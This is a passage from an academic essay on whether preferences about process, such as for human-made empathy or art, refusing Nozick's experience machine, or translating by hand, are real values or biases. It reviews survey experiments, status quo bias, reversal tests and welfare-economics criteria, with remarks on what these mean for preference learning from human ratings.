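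*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply written by AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading them. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose to interact with a human.

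The label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, as one would expect if people want somebody to feel for them. Advice about a quarrel with a sister can be useful whoever wrote it. But "my heart aches for you" is partly a statement about the writer, so the same words mean something different to a reader who thinks the writer has no feelings.

Experiments on art give a similar result that is harder to interpret. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated pictures randomly labeled as human-made or AI-made. People rated the pictures labeled as human-made higher for profundity, worth and beauty. A viewer might reasonably find a picture more profound if she thinks a person meant something by it, but it is less obvious why she should find it more beautiful. The labels may have changed what viewers expected, so that they looked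 for flaws in the pictures labeled as AI-made. If so, part of the difference is a prejudice about quality rather than a preference about process.

In decisions about work, the effect depends on the task. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, gave people descriptions of managerial decisions and varied whether a manager or an algorithm had made them. Participants considered the two about equally fair at allocating and scheduling work, but the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating employees. They may have thought those tasks need human judgement, in which case they were partly objecting to the likely quality of the decisions. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so participants had nothing at stake.

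### When raters do not know the maker

Removing the labels that say whether a reply came from AI or a human can reverse how people rank the replies. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied the real author of a reply separately from the stated one. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Someone who compared only the texts would favour the AI's, even if she would rather hear from a person.

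Removing the label does not stop people from wondering about the maker, either. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic and supportive. These guesses are often wrong. Porter and Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to tell AI-generated poems from poems by well-known poets, and they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, people rated AI poems higher than the poets' work on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but they rated a poem lower when told it came from AI.

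People who label training data for language models usually don't know who or what produced each answer. If they guess, those who prefer human work will give higher ratings to whichever text seems more human. A reward model trained on those ratings would then favour text that passes for human work, which is close to the opposite of what the raters wanted.

If raters know that a model wrote both answers, their choice can't reflect a preference about who wrote them. A rater who would rather not receive sympathy from a machine at all still has to pick the more sympathetic reply, and the model trained on her choices will offer more sympathy.

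## Surveys about the experience machine

Someone who learns that a program wrote a sympathetic letter may value the letter less, although the words are the same. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) raised a similar question about an entire life. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it would seem to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose her experiences two years at a time, coming out briefly to make each new choice. While in the tank, she would not know she was there. Other people could use machines too, so nobody would need her to stay outside and look after them. In a version from 1989, she could plug in for the rest of her life.

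Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the machine and suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to the question of whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. Finally, many people want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans could build.

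Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against *hedonism*, the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us in itself. They argue that if people turn down a lifetime of bliss because it isn't real, the best explanation is that reality is good for them too. The designer of a preference learner only needs to know whether people want a real life, and whether they would still want one after correcting any mistakes in their thinking.

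### How much of this concerns process?

If the end result is just the experience of having written a great novel, then writing one and plugging into the experience machine are two ways of reaching it, and a person who refuses to plug in has a process-dependent preference. But most novelists also want the novel to exist. The machine produces no book, so a novelist could refuse to plug in even if she didn't care how the book was written. Similarly, a doctor might refuse because she wants her patients to recover. For anyone who values more than experience, life in the machine and life outside it differ in their culmination outcomes as well as their processes.

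Of Nozick's reasons, wanting to do things is most clearly about process. Being brave or kind is closer to a result, though people usually become brave by living in a certain way. The wish for contact with reality is partly about process and partly about results. A person with a simulated friend has something that isn't genuine, like the reader of the program's letter, but she also has one fewer real friend.

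Nozick tried to separate these reasons by imagining more machines. A *transformation machine* would turn people into whatever kind of person they wanted to be. A *result machine* would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. The result machine is a purer test of whether people care how outcomes are brought about. It resembles Ana's assistant, since people can read the finished text but Ana did not translate it.

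The experience machine could satisfy some preferences about how things happen. In 1989, Nozick observed that most people would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness, even if the total were the same, and would give up some happiness to have it increase over time. A programmer could easily arrange that, but couldn't give the user real choices while she was in the tank. Nozick thought that people want to choose freely, not just to feel as if they do.

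### Waking up in the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard doubted that people refuse the machine because they value reality. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), he asked students to imagine that they were already connected to it. In the scenario, the people running the machine apologise for a mistake: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was" (quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine*, 2022). The student can go back to her real life, or stay and have her memory of the conversation erased.

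De Brigard gave different groups of about 24 students different information about that real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the share of each group that chose reality:

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

The prison result shows that people will accept an illusion to avoid a terrible life. Nozick had already excluded such comparisons, because someone who values reality can still prefer a pleasant illusion to torture.

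The Monaco result is more surprising, because half of these students turned down a life that would have been both real and luxurious. Neither love of reality nor love of pleasure explains that very well, unless the students doubted they would enjoy being rich artists. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they have known, whether it is real or virtual.

In another version, De Brigard stressed that life outside was nothing like the life the students knew. According to Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 59% stayed in the machine, compared with 46% in the version without details. We would expect an increase if unfamiliarity puts people off, but in groups of this size the difference amounts to about three students.

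### Smith's criticisms

The philosopher Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's surveys in 2011. According to Weijers, Smith objected that the groups were small and consisted only of students, and that De Brigard said little about how he had run the surveys. Smith also thought the reversed scenario changed more than the starting point. A student who left the machine would lose everyone she had ever known and have to start again among strangers, and it is not obviously irrational to want to stay with people one loves.

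Smith tested both possibilities. In one version, people who left the machine had to start a new life, and 71% stayed. In another, they would find the same people and places outside, so they would lose nothing by leaving. Weijers accepts that Smith's experiments suggest the loss of relationships may have made status quo bias look stronger in De Brigard's results, but thinks some bias would remain.

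Smith's more radical objection was that surveys cannot test the experience machine at all. Smith argued that people filling in a form feel little of the confusion, disbelief and fear they would feel if they really faced the choice, and that they tend to answer as the people they would like to be. Weijers (2012), in *We Can Test the Experience Machine*, replied that Nozick and De Brigard wanted to know what people think is best for them, and that people judge this better when they are calm. Weijers also argued that the objection would count against philosophers who consult their own reactions to such cases.

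Smith (2012), in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, answered that nobody had shown that calm answers reveal people's stable preferences. Smith had run nine tests in three countries, telling people to imagine really facing the choice, and got the opposite results to De Brigard's. He thinks such tests fail whatever instructions people get, so he did not offer his results as better evidence.

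Smith is probably right that survey answers are a poor guide to what people would do. But comparing answers to different versions of the scenario can still be informative. If all respondents are equally calm, a difference in answers between two versions must come from the scenarios, the groups who read them, or chance.

### Choosing for Boris

Weijers first tested Nozick's own scenario, which De Brigard had not tested. Of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, 66 (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about 34% of the students who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as worrying that the machine would break down. If we exclude those 22 or so students, 44 of the remaining 57 (77%) still chose reality.

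Weijers also attributed some answers to an overactive imagination, including the complaint that the machine seemed unnatural. The encyclopedia reasonably objects that artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing to plug in. Treating every such answer as a mistake would exclude part of the preference the survey was supposed to measure.

Weijers wrote a scenario meant to reduce these problems. In it, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and society.

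Boris has lived both ways, so neither choice simply continues his present life. He is also a stranger to the students, so their own attachments should matter less. About 55% of the roughly 80 students who answered said Boris should choose the machine, compared with 16% who chose it for themselves in Nozick's scenario.

Only part of that difference comes from balancing Boris's past. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, attributes about 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to asking about a stranger, and another 12 to neutralising the status quo. Weijers assumes that people judge more rationally when they are less involved, but they may also know less about what matters. A student deciding for herself can think of the friends she would leave behind, but she isn't told the names of Boris's friends.

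Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists have used results like these to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their view. Weijers concluded more cautiously that answers about Boris give no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. After all, about 45% chose reality for Boris even though the machine would have been vastly more enjoyable.

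### Pills, philosophers and a world of pure pleasure

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared Nozick's machine with an "experience pill", which makes experiences more pleasant without replacing the world that people perceive. Someone who takes the pill can still write her own novel and see her real friends. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% accepted a short version of the machine and 53% accepted the pill.

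More people accepted the pill than the machine, which suggests that many object to what the machine takes away and not only to artificial pleasure. However, the pill is also more familiar than a tank and disrupts a person's life much less, so status quo bias would produce the same result. A preference for feelings that suit the situation could explain why many people refused even the pill.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) found evidence that philosophers are not much better than laypeople at following the rules of a thought experiment. Philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the case and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople either rejected a stipulation or imagined something that the scenario did not contain. One philosopher objected, "I cannot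 ignore my husband and son."

Löhr also discusses people who refuse the machine themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. This pattern may reveal a bias, but the two answers can be consistent. Ana could advise a busy colleague to let the assistant translate and still want to translate her own texts, because she knows the colleague doesn't enjoy the work as she does. The difference is harder to defend if the adviser knows nothing about the stranger and assumes he has no attachments of his own.

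In 2021, K. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about connecting every sentient being to a machine that produces constant bliss without any virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Such a world contains no novels or friendships, real or simulated, so people may have rejected it as boring or empty. They may also have been judging what would be right for the world instead of what would be best for themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they cared how their experiences came about.

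### What follows from the reversal?

De Brigard concluded that much of people's apparent preference for reality is status quo bias, a reluctance to change. People who start in reality mostly stay there, but many people who start in the machine stay there too. If people chose only by comparing reality with pleasure, it should not matter which life they already had.

To see how far this argument goes, let $d$ be how much better reality seems to someone than the machine, after allowing for any pleasure she would give up. Let $s$ be the extra weight she gives to whichever life she already has. If she starts in reality, she stays there when

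$$d + s > 0.$$

If she starts in the machine, she leaves it only when

$$d - s > 0.$$

Weijers found that 84% of participants chose reality when they imagined starting there. De Brigard found that 54% chose it when they imagined starting in the machine and were given no details about life outside. If the two groups were alike and were comparing the same two lives, 54% would choose reality from either starting point, 16% would choose the machine from either, and the other 30% would keep whichever life they had.

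On these figures, just over a third of the refusals in Nozick's case depend on the starting point. The rest come from people who prefer reality strongly enough to leave the machine for it. So the reversal would weaken, but not eliminate, the evidence that people value reality. The split is very uncertain, however. De Brigard's group had only about 24 students, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

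The two groups also compared different lives. Nozick offers any experiences a person could want, while De Brigard's students were choosing whether to keep the life they knew. The cases also differ in where a person's loved ones are. In Nozick's case, a woman who loves her brother has a reason to stay in reality, because he is there. In the reversed case, she learns that her brother is part of a program and that nobody she loves is outside. She might value real relationships equally in both cases and still answer differently, because leaving the machine would not give her any of the relationships she had valued.

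The same difficulty affects an earlier scenario from *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013). You learn at a conference that you are in a machine, and take a pill to visit reality. Reality is a little duller than the life you know. Most of your friends and family are in machines of their own or don't exist, and your father is not the man you know as Dad. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's case, and attributes this to status quo bias. But the scenario also removes most of the people who gave respondents a reason to prefer reality.

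Even if $s$ is greater than zero, it need not be a bias. Weijers defines status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference for things to stay the same. Reversing the starting point can reveal such a preference, but not whether it is inappropriate. A person may prefer her present life merely because it is the present one, or because she has friends and unfinished work in it, or because she is cautious about an irreversible move to a life she knows little about. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, mentions risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a factor that may influence people's choices. Such caution disregards the scenario's terms if they guarantee how the new life will turn out, but De Brigard's students who were told nothing about life outside had no such guarantee.

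### Status quo bias outside the machine

The status quo explanation is more plausible because researchers have found that people also favour the status quo in ordinary decisions. Weijers describes a study of electricity customers in which one group had more reliable but more expensive service than the other. When researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% in each group preferred the one labelled as their current service, and only 6% preferred what the other group had. Some customers may have had good reasons, such as equipment that could not cope with power cuts, but it would be surprising if such reasons explained the whole difference.

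William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser first demonstrated status quo bias experimentally in 1988. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of their decision scenarios in two experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. Xiao and colleagues found strong support for the bias in decisions about budgets, investments and college jobs, but not in a choice of car colour.

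These results give reason to expect some status quo bias in answers about the experience machine. They can't show how much, because its strength clearly depends on the decision. An investor who keeps an inherited portfolio also gives up very little that she could love for its own sake, whereas someone who enters the machine gives up her friends.

### The people one would leave behind

Weijers later tested how much relationships matter by asking 140 Americans to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. Life inside would be much more enjoyable, and they would meet improved versions of their favourite people, but none of those people would be real. When asked what would be best for them, 58% said they should refuse.

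Another 101 people read a version of the offer which added that all their family, friends and dependents had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. Only 32% of this group said they should refuse.

Staying in reality was the status quo in both versions, so a simple preference for the status quo should have favoured staying in both. A defender of the status quo explanation could reply that the status quo had already changed once everybody left. But then the status quo that people want to keep consists largely of particular people, and wanting to keep it looks less like a mistake.

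Guilt may also explain the 26-point difference. In the first version, people may have felt guilty about abandoning their families, even though Weijers told them to ignore the effects on others, while in the second they had nobody left to abandon. Some refusals in the first version may therefore reflect a sense of duty rather than a belief that real relationships are better for the person who has them.

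Weijers concluded that people matter more than reality. But the 58% in the first version turned down simulated friends who would have been better company than their real ones. Unless they were acting from duty, many of them apparently wanted their actual friends, not just the experience of having friends.

Individual differences may matter too. In the first of these surveys, Weijers (2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*) found that people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept. Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so some of these links could be due to chance. Still, the link with depression would make sense, since an unhappy person gives up less by leaving her present life.

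### Equal happiness

Boris's machine life was much more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that someone could choose the machine for him and still think reality is good in itself, if they think pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results fit this view, because students were much more willing to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for one in prison.

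Rowland therefore rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way. His best experiences so far were split evenly between the machine and reality. Both new lives would be very different from the respondent's own, and Boris would die if he chose neither. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

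The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because people could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two boxes. People also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. The reply seems convincing on this point, because a missing third option can't easily explain a result of 73 to 8.

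A more serious objection is the "freebie problem" described in *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018). Boris loses nothing by living in reality in this version, so even someone nearly certain that only pleasure matters should choose reality for him, in case she is wrong. Similarly, Ana might choose to translate a text herself if it took her no longer than handing it over, but that wouldn't show that she would give up two hours to do it.

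Rowland's study shows the direction of the preference but not its strength. Judging its strength requires cases where choosing reality means giving up enjoyment, such as Weijers's original Boris scenario, in which about 45% still chose the less enjoyable real life for him. Boris's past had been split evenly between the machine and reality, so a simple preference for the status quo explains those answers poorly. They remain the best evidence in these surveys that a substantial minority would give up a lot of pleasure for reality.

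The answers don't show how many people cared about process. Outside the machine, Boris could write a novel that others would read, and some people may have wanted him to have that novel, whoever wrote it. A change that Weijers made between two rounds of the survey comes closer to separating process from outcome. In the 2011 scenario, people in the machine really did make autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60%) thought Boris should connect. In the 2012 scenario, they only felt as if they did, and about 55% thought he should. A drop of that size could easily be chance. A survey about Nozick's result machine would be a better test, because the novel would exist either way and people would only be judging whether it mattered that Boris had written it.

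## Telling a value from a bias

Someone who refuses the experience machine may want a real life, or may just be reluctant to change the one she has. Ana's wish to translate raises the same doubt. To tell a value from a bias, philosophers, psychologists and economists have mostly suggested changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question, and checking whether the preference changes with it. People disagree about what shouldn't matter, so these tests can conflict.

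### Correct information

The most familiar test is whether a person would keep a preference if they knew the facts. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, call a decision bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss this standard and a narrower one from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Kőszegi and Rabin infer a person's beliefs from the gambles they accept, compare those beliefs with the real odds, and work out what the person would have chosen knowing those odds.

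The test works best when everyone agrees on the goal. In some energy markets, suppliers sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely call this a mistake, because hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same electricity. Ana's case has no such agreed goal. Correcting her belief that the assistant writes stilted prose might reduce the share of texts she translates from 80% to 60%, but we would still need to explain why she translates that 60%.

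Information can also destroy what a person wants. Telling a viewer the murderer's name is no test of her wish to discover it gradually, because she then no longer can. And someone has to select and present the facts, so if Ana changes her mind after an hour of statistics about the assistant's accuracy, she may be responding more to the emphasis than to the numbers.

### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias in ethical judgements, such as that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences. They ask people who say this whether lowering intelligence would be good. People who think a change in either direction would make things worse imply that the present level is better than any nearby level. That would be a coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord ask for a reason, and suspect status quo bias if nobody can give one.

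Sometimes there is a reason to resist a change. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit to make up for it.

Suppose Ana translates 80% of her texts and would dislike both 70% and 90%. Her answer to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is that she chose 80% because she likes it best. The test is therefore more useful when something other than her own judgement set the level, such as an employer's rule or a software default. It also needs a quantity that can go up or down, so it is hard to apply to questions like whether a friend wrote a letter.

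Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, starts with a poison in the water supply that will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, and most people would want to use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

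A change in Ana's circumstances could provide a similar test. Suppose her child's school starts closing early, and she gives the assistant half her texts to keep her evenings free. A year later the school returns to its old hours. If she takes the texts back, she gives up free time and breaks a year-old routine, so habit is a poor explanation for her choice. If she leaves them with the assistant, she may have discovered that she prefers the free time, or she may just have a new habit.

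This test can mistake a process preference for a bias. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that they mainly set aside the possibility that a state's value depends on how it came about. Someone who cares how a state came about could consistently accept the therapy as a remedy for poisoning and reject it as an improvement. Ana might similarly welcome help in a difficult year but not in an ordinary one.

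### Wording and price

In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first had a certain result and the second was a gamble. When told that the first would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when told that 400 people would die under it. The two descriptions are equivalent, so many of the answers must have depended on the wording.

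A preference that changes when the question is reworded is suspect, but the change doesn't show which answer was right. Different wordings can also draw attention to different things that matter, such as the time Ana would gain by delegating and the work she would lose. A stable preference isn't proven to be a value either, because it may rest on a firmly held false belief that rewording doesn't change.

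Economists often look at what people will give up for a process, which helps to distinguish those who care about it from those who only say they do. But the amount also depends on how one asks. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. Their median price was $7.12. Other students chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, and their median value was $3.12, even though both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money.

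Ana might likewise demand more to give up a text she already considers hers than she would sacrifice to get it. People will also pay to satisfy preferences that rest on mistakes. Someone who greatly overestimates the risk of a flood will pay too much for insurance, and that willingness to pay measures how strong the preference is but not whether it is sensible.

### Pointing out the inconsistency

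The statistician Leonard Savage once noticed that his preferences violated his own theory. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom. Savage redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, saw that only 11 tickets made any difference to either choice, and reversed his second preference. He wrote that he had "corrected an error".

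*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports an experiment on this kind of reflection with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

1. The subjects saw general rules for choosing between lotteries, illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or would rather choose themselves. Six rules were standard axioms, including transitivity, independence and the contraction property. Six others were their opposites, such as choosing $C$ over $A$ after preferring $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$.
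2. They made 33 choices between actual lotteries, which the researchers had designed to produce violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had wanted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Decisions from every stage could determine subjects' pay. About 85% of subjects selected each standard rule, compared with about 10% for the opposite rules. But selecting a standard rule didn't make subjects more likely to follow it. Those who had selected one violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

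The table shows what happened when people saw the conflicts. The last two rows come from a separate online experiment with 500 people, which focused on independence.

| Rule in conflict with choices | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposite rules, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
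| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people themselves came to regard as mistakes. But some of the revisions may have been deference to whatever rule was on the screen. As the second row shows, people also changed their choices to fit a deliberately unattractive rule in a fifth of the conflicts with it. Online, people deferred to independence and to its opposite equally often. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

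In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and ran a replication with 451 people that focused on the contraction property. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for the contraction property and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

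So there is little evidence that the mother who flips a coin, violating independence, would change her mind if a researcher explained the axiom to her. The polite guest with the cake violates the contraction property, which people do seem to want to follow when they choose between lotteries. But manners play no part in those lottery choices. If a researcher told the guest that her two choices were inconsistent, she could reply that he had ignored her wish to leave the largest slice for someone else.

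According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a few experiments since 2010 have tested whether people regard their violations of choice axioms as mistakes.

### Well-being and reasons

Economists who study happiness would check whether people are better off later for having followed a preference. Infante and colleagues warn that answers about happiness depend on context too, because people give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about when asked. Satisfaction can also fade while a benefit remains. Di Foggia and Arrigo (2025), in *Review, Evolution, and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept*, give the example of air conditioning, which people stop noticing until it breaks. A self-employed person might similarly stop noticing her independence but still benefit from it.

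A more basic problem is that this test assumes people want only to feel better. Anyone who prefers an unhappy truth to a pleasant illusion will fail it, even if she understands exactly what she is giving up.

The last test is whether the person can give a reason for the preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a judgement based on everything the person thinks relevant, and Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes also depends on reasons. Infante and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want chocolate next week. But there are good reasons for wanting either an apple or chocolate, so the test can show that it is a mistake to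 let current hunger affect the choice, but not which snack to choose.

It also favours people who are good with words. Ana could defend a mere habit with an eloquent speech about craftsmanship, while a colleague who loves the work might only be able to say that she likes it.

### Five preferences compared

In the table, "for" means the results support treating the preference as a value, and "against" means they suggest it is a bias. A question mark means the studies described in earlier sections did not test the point, though others may have.

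| Test | Deciding for oneself | Fair procedure | Human-made work | Refusing the machine | Judging by peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct information | For | ? | Mixed | For | ? |
| Reversal | Weakly for | ? | ? | Mixed | Does not apply |
| Wording | Weakly for | ? | ? | Against | Against |
| Willingness to pay | For | Mixed | ? | For, but hypothetical | ? |
| Endorsement after inconsistency | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
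| Later well-being | Mixed | Mixed | For, in the short term | Against, by design | Depends on the measure |
| A reason | For | For | For sympathy, less so for beauty | For | Mixed |

The wish to decide for oneself has the best support, since people pay for control even after researchers allow for overconfidence. In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, the principal started with the right to decide, so she may have overvalued it as the students given mugs overvalued them. But participants in Owens and colleagues' study started with neither bet and still favoured betting on themselves. The main contrary evidence concerns well-being, because the extra satisfaction of self-employment may not last.

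People can easily give a reason for valuing fair procedures, but that reason is hard to separate from the money they expect to receive. To separate the two, a researcher could tell litigants what a court would award and see whether the quality of the hearing still affected their decisions.

How to interpret tests of people's preference for human-made work depends on whether their judgement is better informed before or after they learn the source. People felt more heard by replies from AI until they learned where the replies came from. The label may have triggered a prejudice, or people may have misjudged the replies until they knew who wrote them. Prejudice is the more convincing explanation when people are judging the beauty of a picture, but misjudgement is more convincing when they are judging sympathy.

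The tests conflict most on the experience machine. Most refusals don't depend on misunderstanding the scenario, and people can give good reasons for them, but many answers differ when the starting point changes or the question is about a stranger. The well-being test counts against refusing only because Nozick stipulated that the machine would be more pleasant, so that result adds no evidence.

Early and colleagues left open whether a system should correct the ratings of the traveller who judged her holidays by their peak and end. Measuring her well-being doesn't settle this, because someone has to decide whether to add up her daily ratings or use her overall rating from memory. She has a reason for her choice if she wants a holiday to end well, but not if she has just forgotten the dull days. A simple version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's test would be to show her both her daily and overall ratings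 and ask which holiday she would repeat.

### Bernheim and Rangel: welfare from choices alone

Several of these tests depend on what a person would prefer if she made no mistakes, and so assume that such a preference exists. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to do without that assumption in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008). They say that a person unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle. They also say that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices.

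Their approach separates the objects people choose from the conditions in which they choose. In a cafeteria, the dishes are objects and their positions on the counter are conditions. If someone takes the fruit wherever it stands, she is better off with fruit by this criterion. If she takes whatever is at the front, the criterion gives no ranking. An analyst can fill some of these gaps by discarding choices made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information or act on it.

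Ana translates 80% of her texts and delegates 20%, so neither option is unambiguously chosen. If she delegated the 20% only because she misread a button, an analyst could discard those choices and rank translating higher. But if she delegated them knowingly, the criterion doesn't rank either option above the other, even though she chose to translate four times as often.

This caution has drawbacks, but it also avoids some guesswork. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly runs into serious conceptual difficulties, so he prefers to define welfare by choice.

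The criterion still depends on how the analyst describes the objects, however. If the analyst lists only finished texts as objects, then who translated them becomes a mere condition, like a dish's position on the counter, and Ana's preference disappears from the analysis. The analyst has to decide what belongs to the object before applying Bernheim and Rangel's method, which provides no way to make that decision.

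### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists go further, treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Infante and colleagues object that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain many of the shell's faults, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would form consistent preferences.

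One candidate is the slow, reflective kind of thinking that Kahneman calls System 2. Infante and colleagues see no obvious reason to expect that System 2 could produce a complete set of preferences by itself, because it evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and seems to assist that thinking with difficult problems.

They illustrate the objection with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but has perfect information, attention, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts don't determine how he should weigh enjoyment against health. If his own judgement doesn't settle this either, he can take whichever is in front without making any error of reasoning. Removing all Joe's errors would then reveal no hidden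 preference for fruit or for cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't tell from behaviour alone which of a person's choices express her preferences and which express her biases. Infante and colleagues raise the possibility that in some cases there is no preference beneath the bias. Even Savage's correction is compatible with this, because he could have removed his inconsistency by changing his first choice instead of his second. He decided between them by consulting his feelings about a third choice, and someone else could reasonably have decided the other way.

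One reply is that purification does not need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, reasoning well) from structural rationality (roughly, having attitudes that fit together). An economist can then work out which preferences would fit together without claiming that some part of the person already holds them.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) also rejects the inner agent and suggests that purified preferences are those a person *ought* to have, given her desires and commitments. But Thoma argues that several sets of preferences may be equally good. Suppose one flat is small and tasteful with a short commute, and another is large, tacky and close to nature. Someone might choose the first after a bad commute and the second after seeing pictures of a forest. Perhaps she ought to settle on one, but nothing she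 cares about determines which. An economist who chooses for her, perhaps by favouring the healthier flat, brings in a value that is not hers.

Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives the objection because it can leave two options unranked. Infante and colleagues would also let economists adjust inconsistent data to fit a model, as long as they don't claim to have discovered what people really wanted.

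The objection is persuasive against the idea that there is a definite preference behind every inconsistency. It has less force when people share an obvious goal, and Infante and colleagues accept that customers who overpay for electricity are making a mistake. Ana's case could be either kind. She may love translating, she may be wasting her time, or she may never have decided how much the work is worth to her.

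### When a bias becomes a value

Suppose Ana began translating by hand because the early assistant was poor, and continued out of habit after it improved. In the second year, she might have admitted that only habit kept her going. By the tenth, she loves the work and has friends who are translators. She can give reasons for translating by hand, knows how good the assistant is, and still gives up time she could spend on well-paid work.

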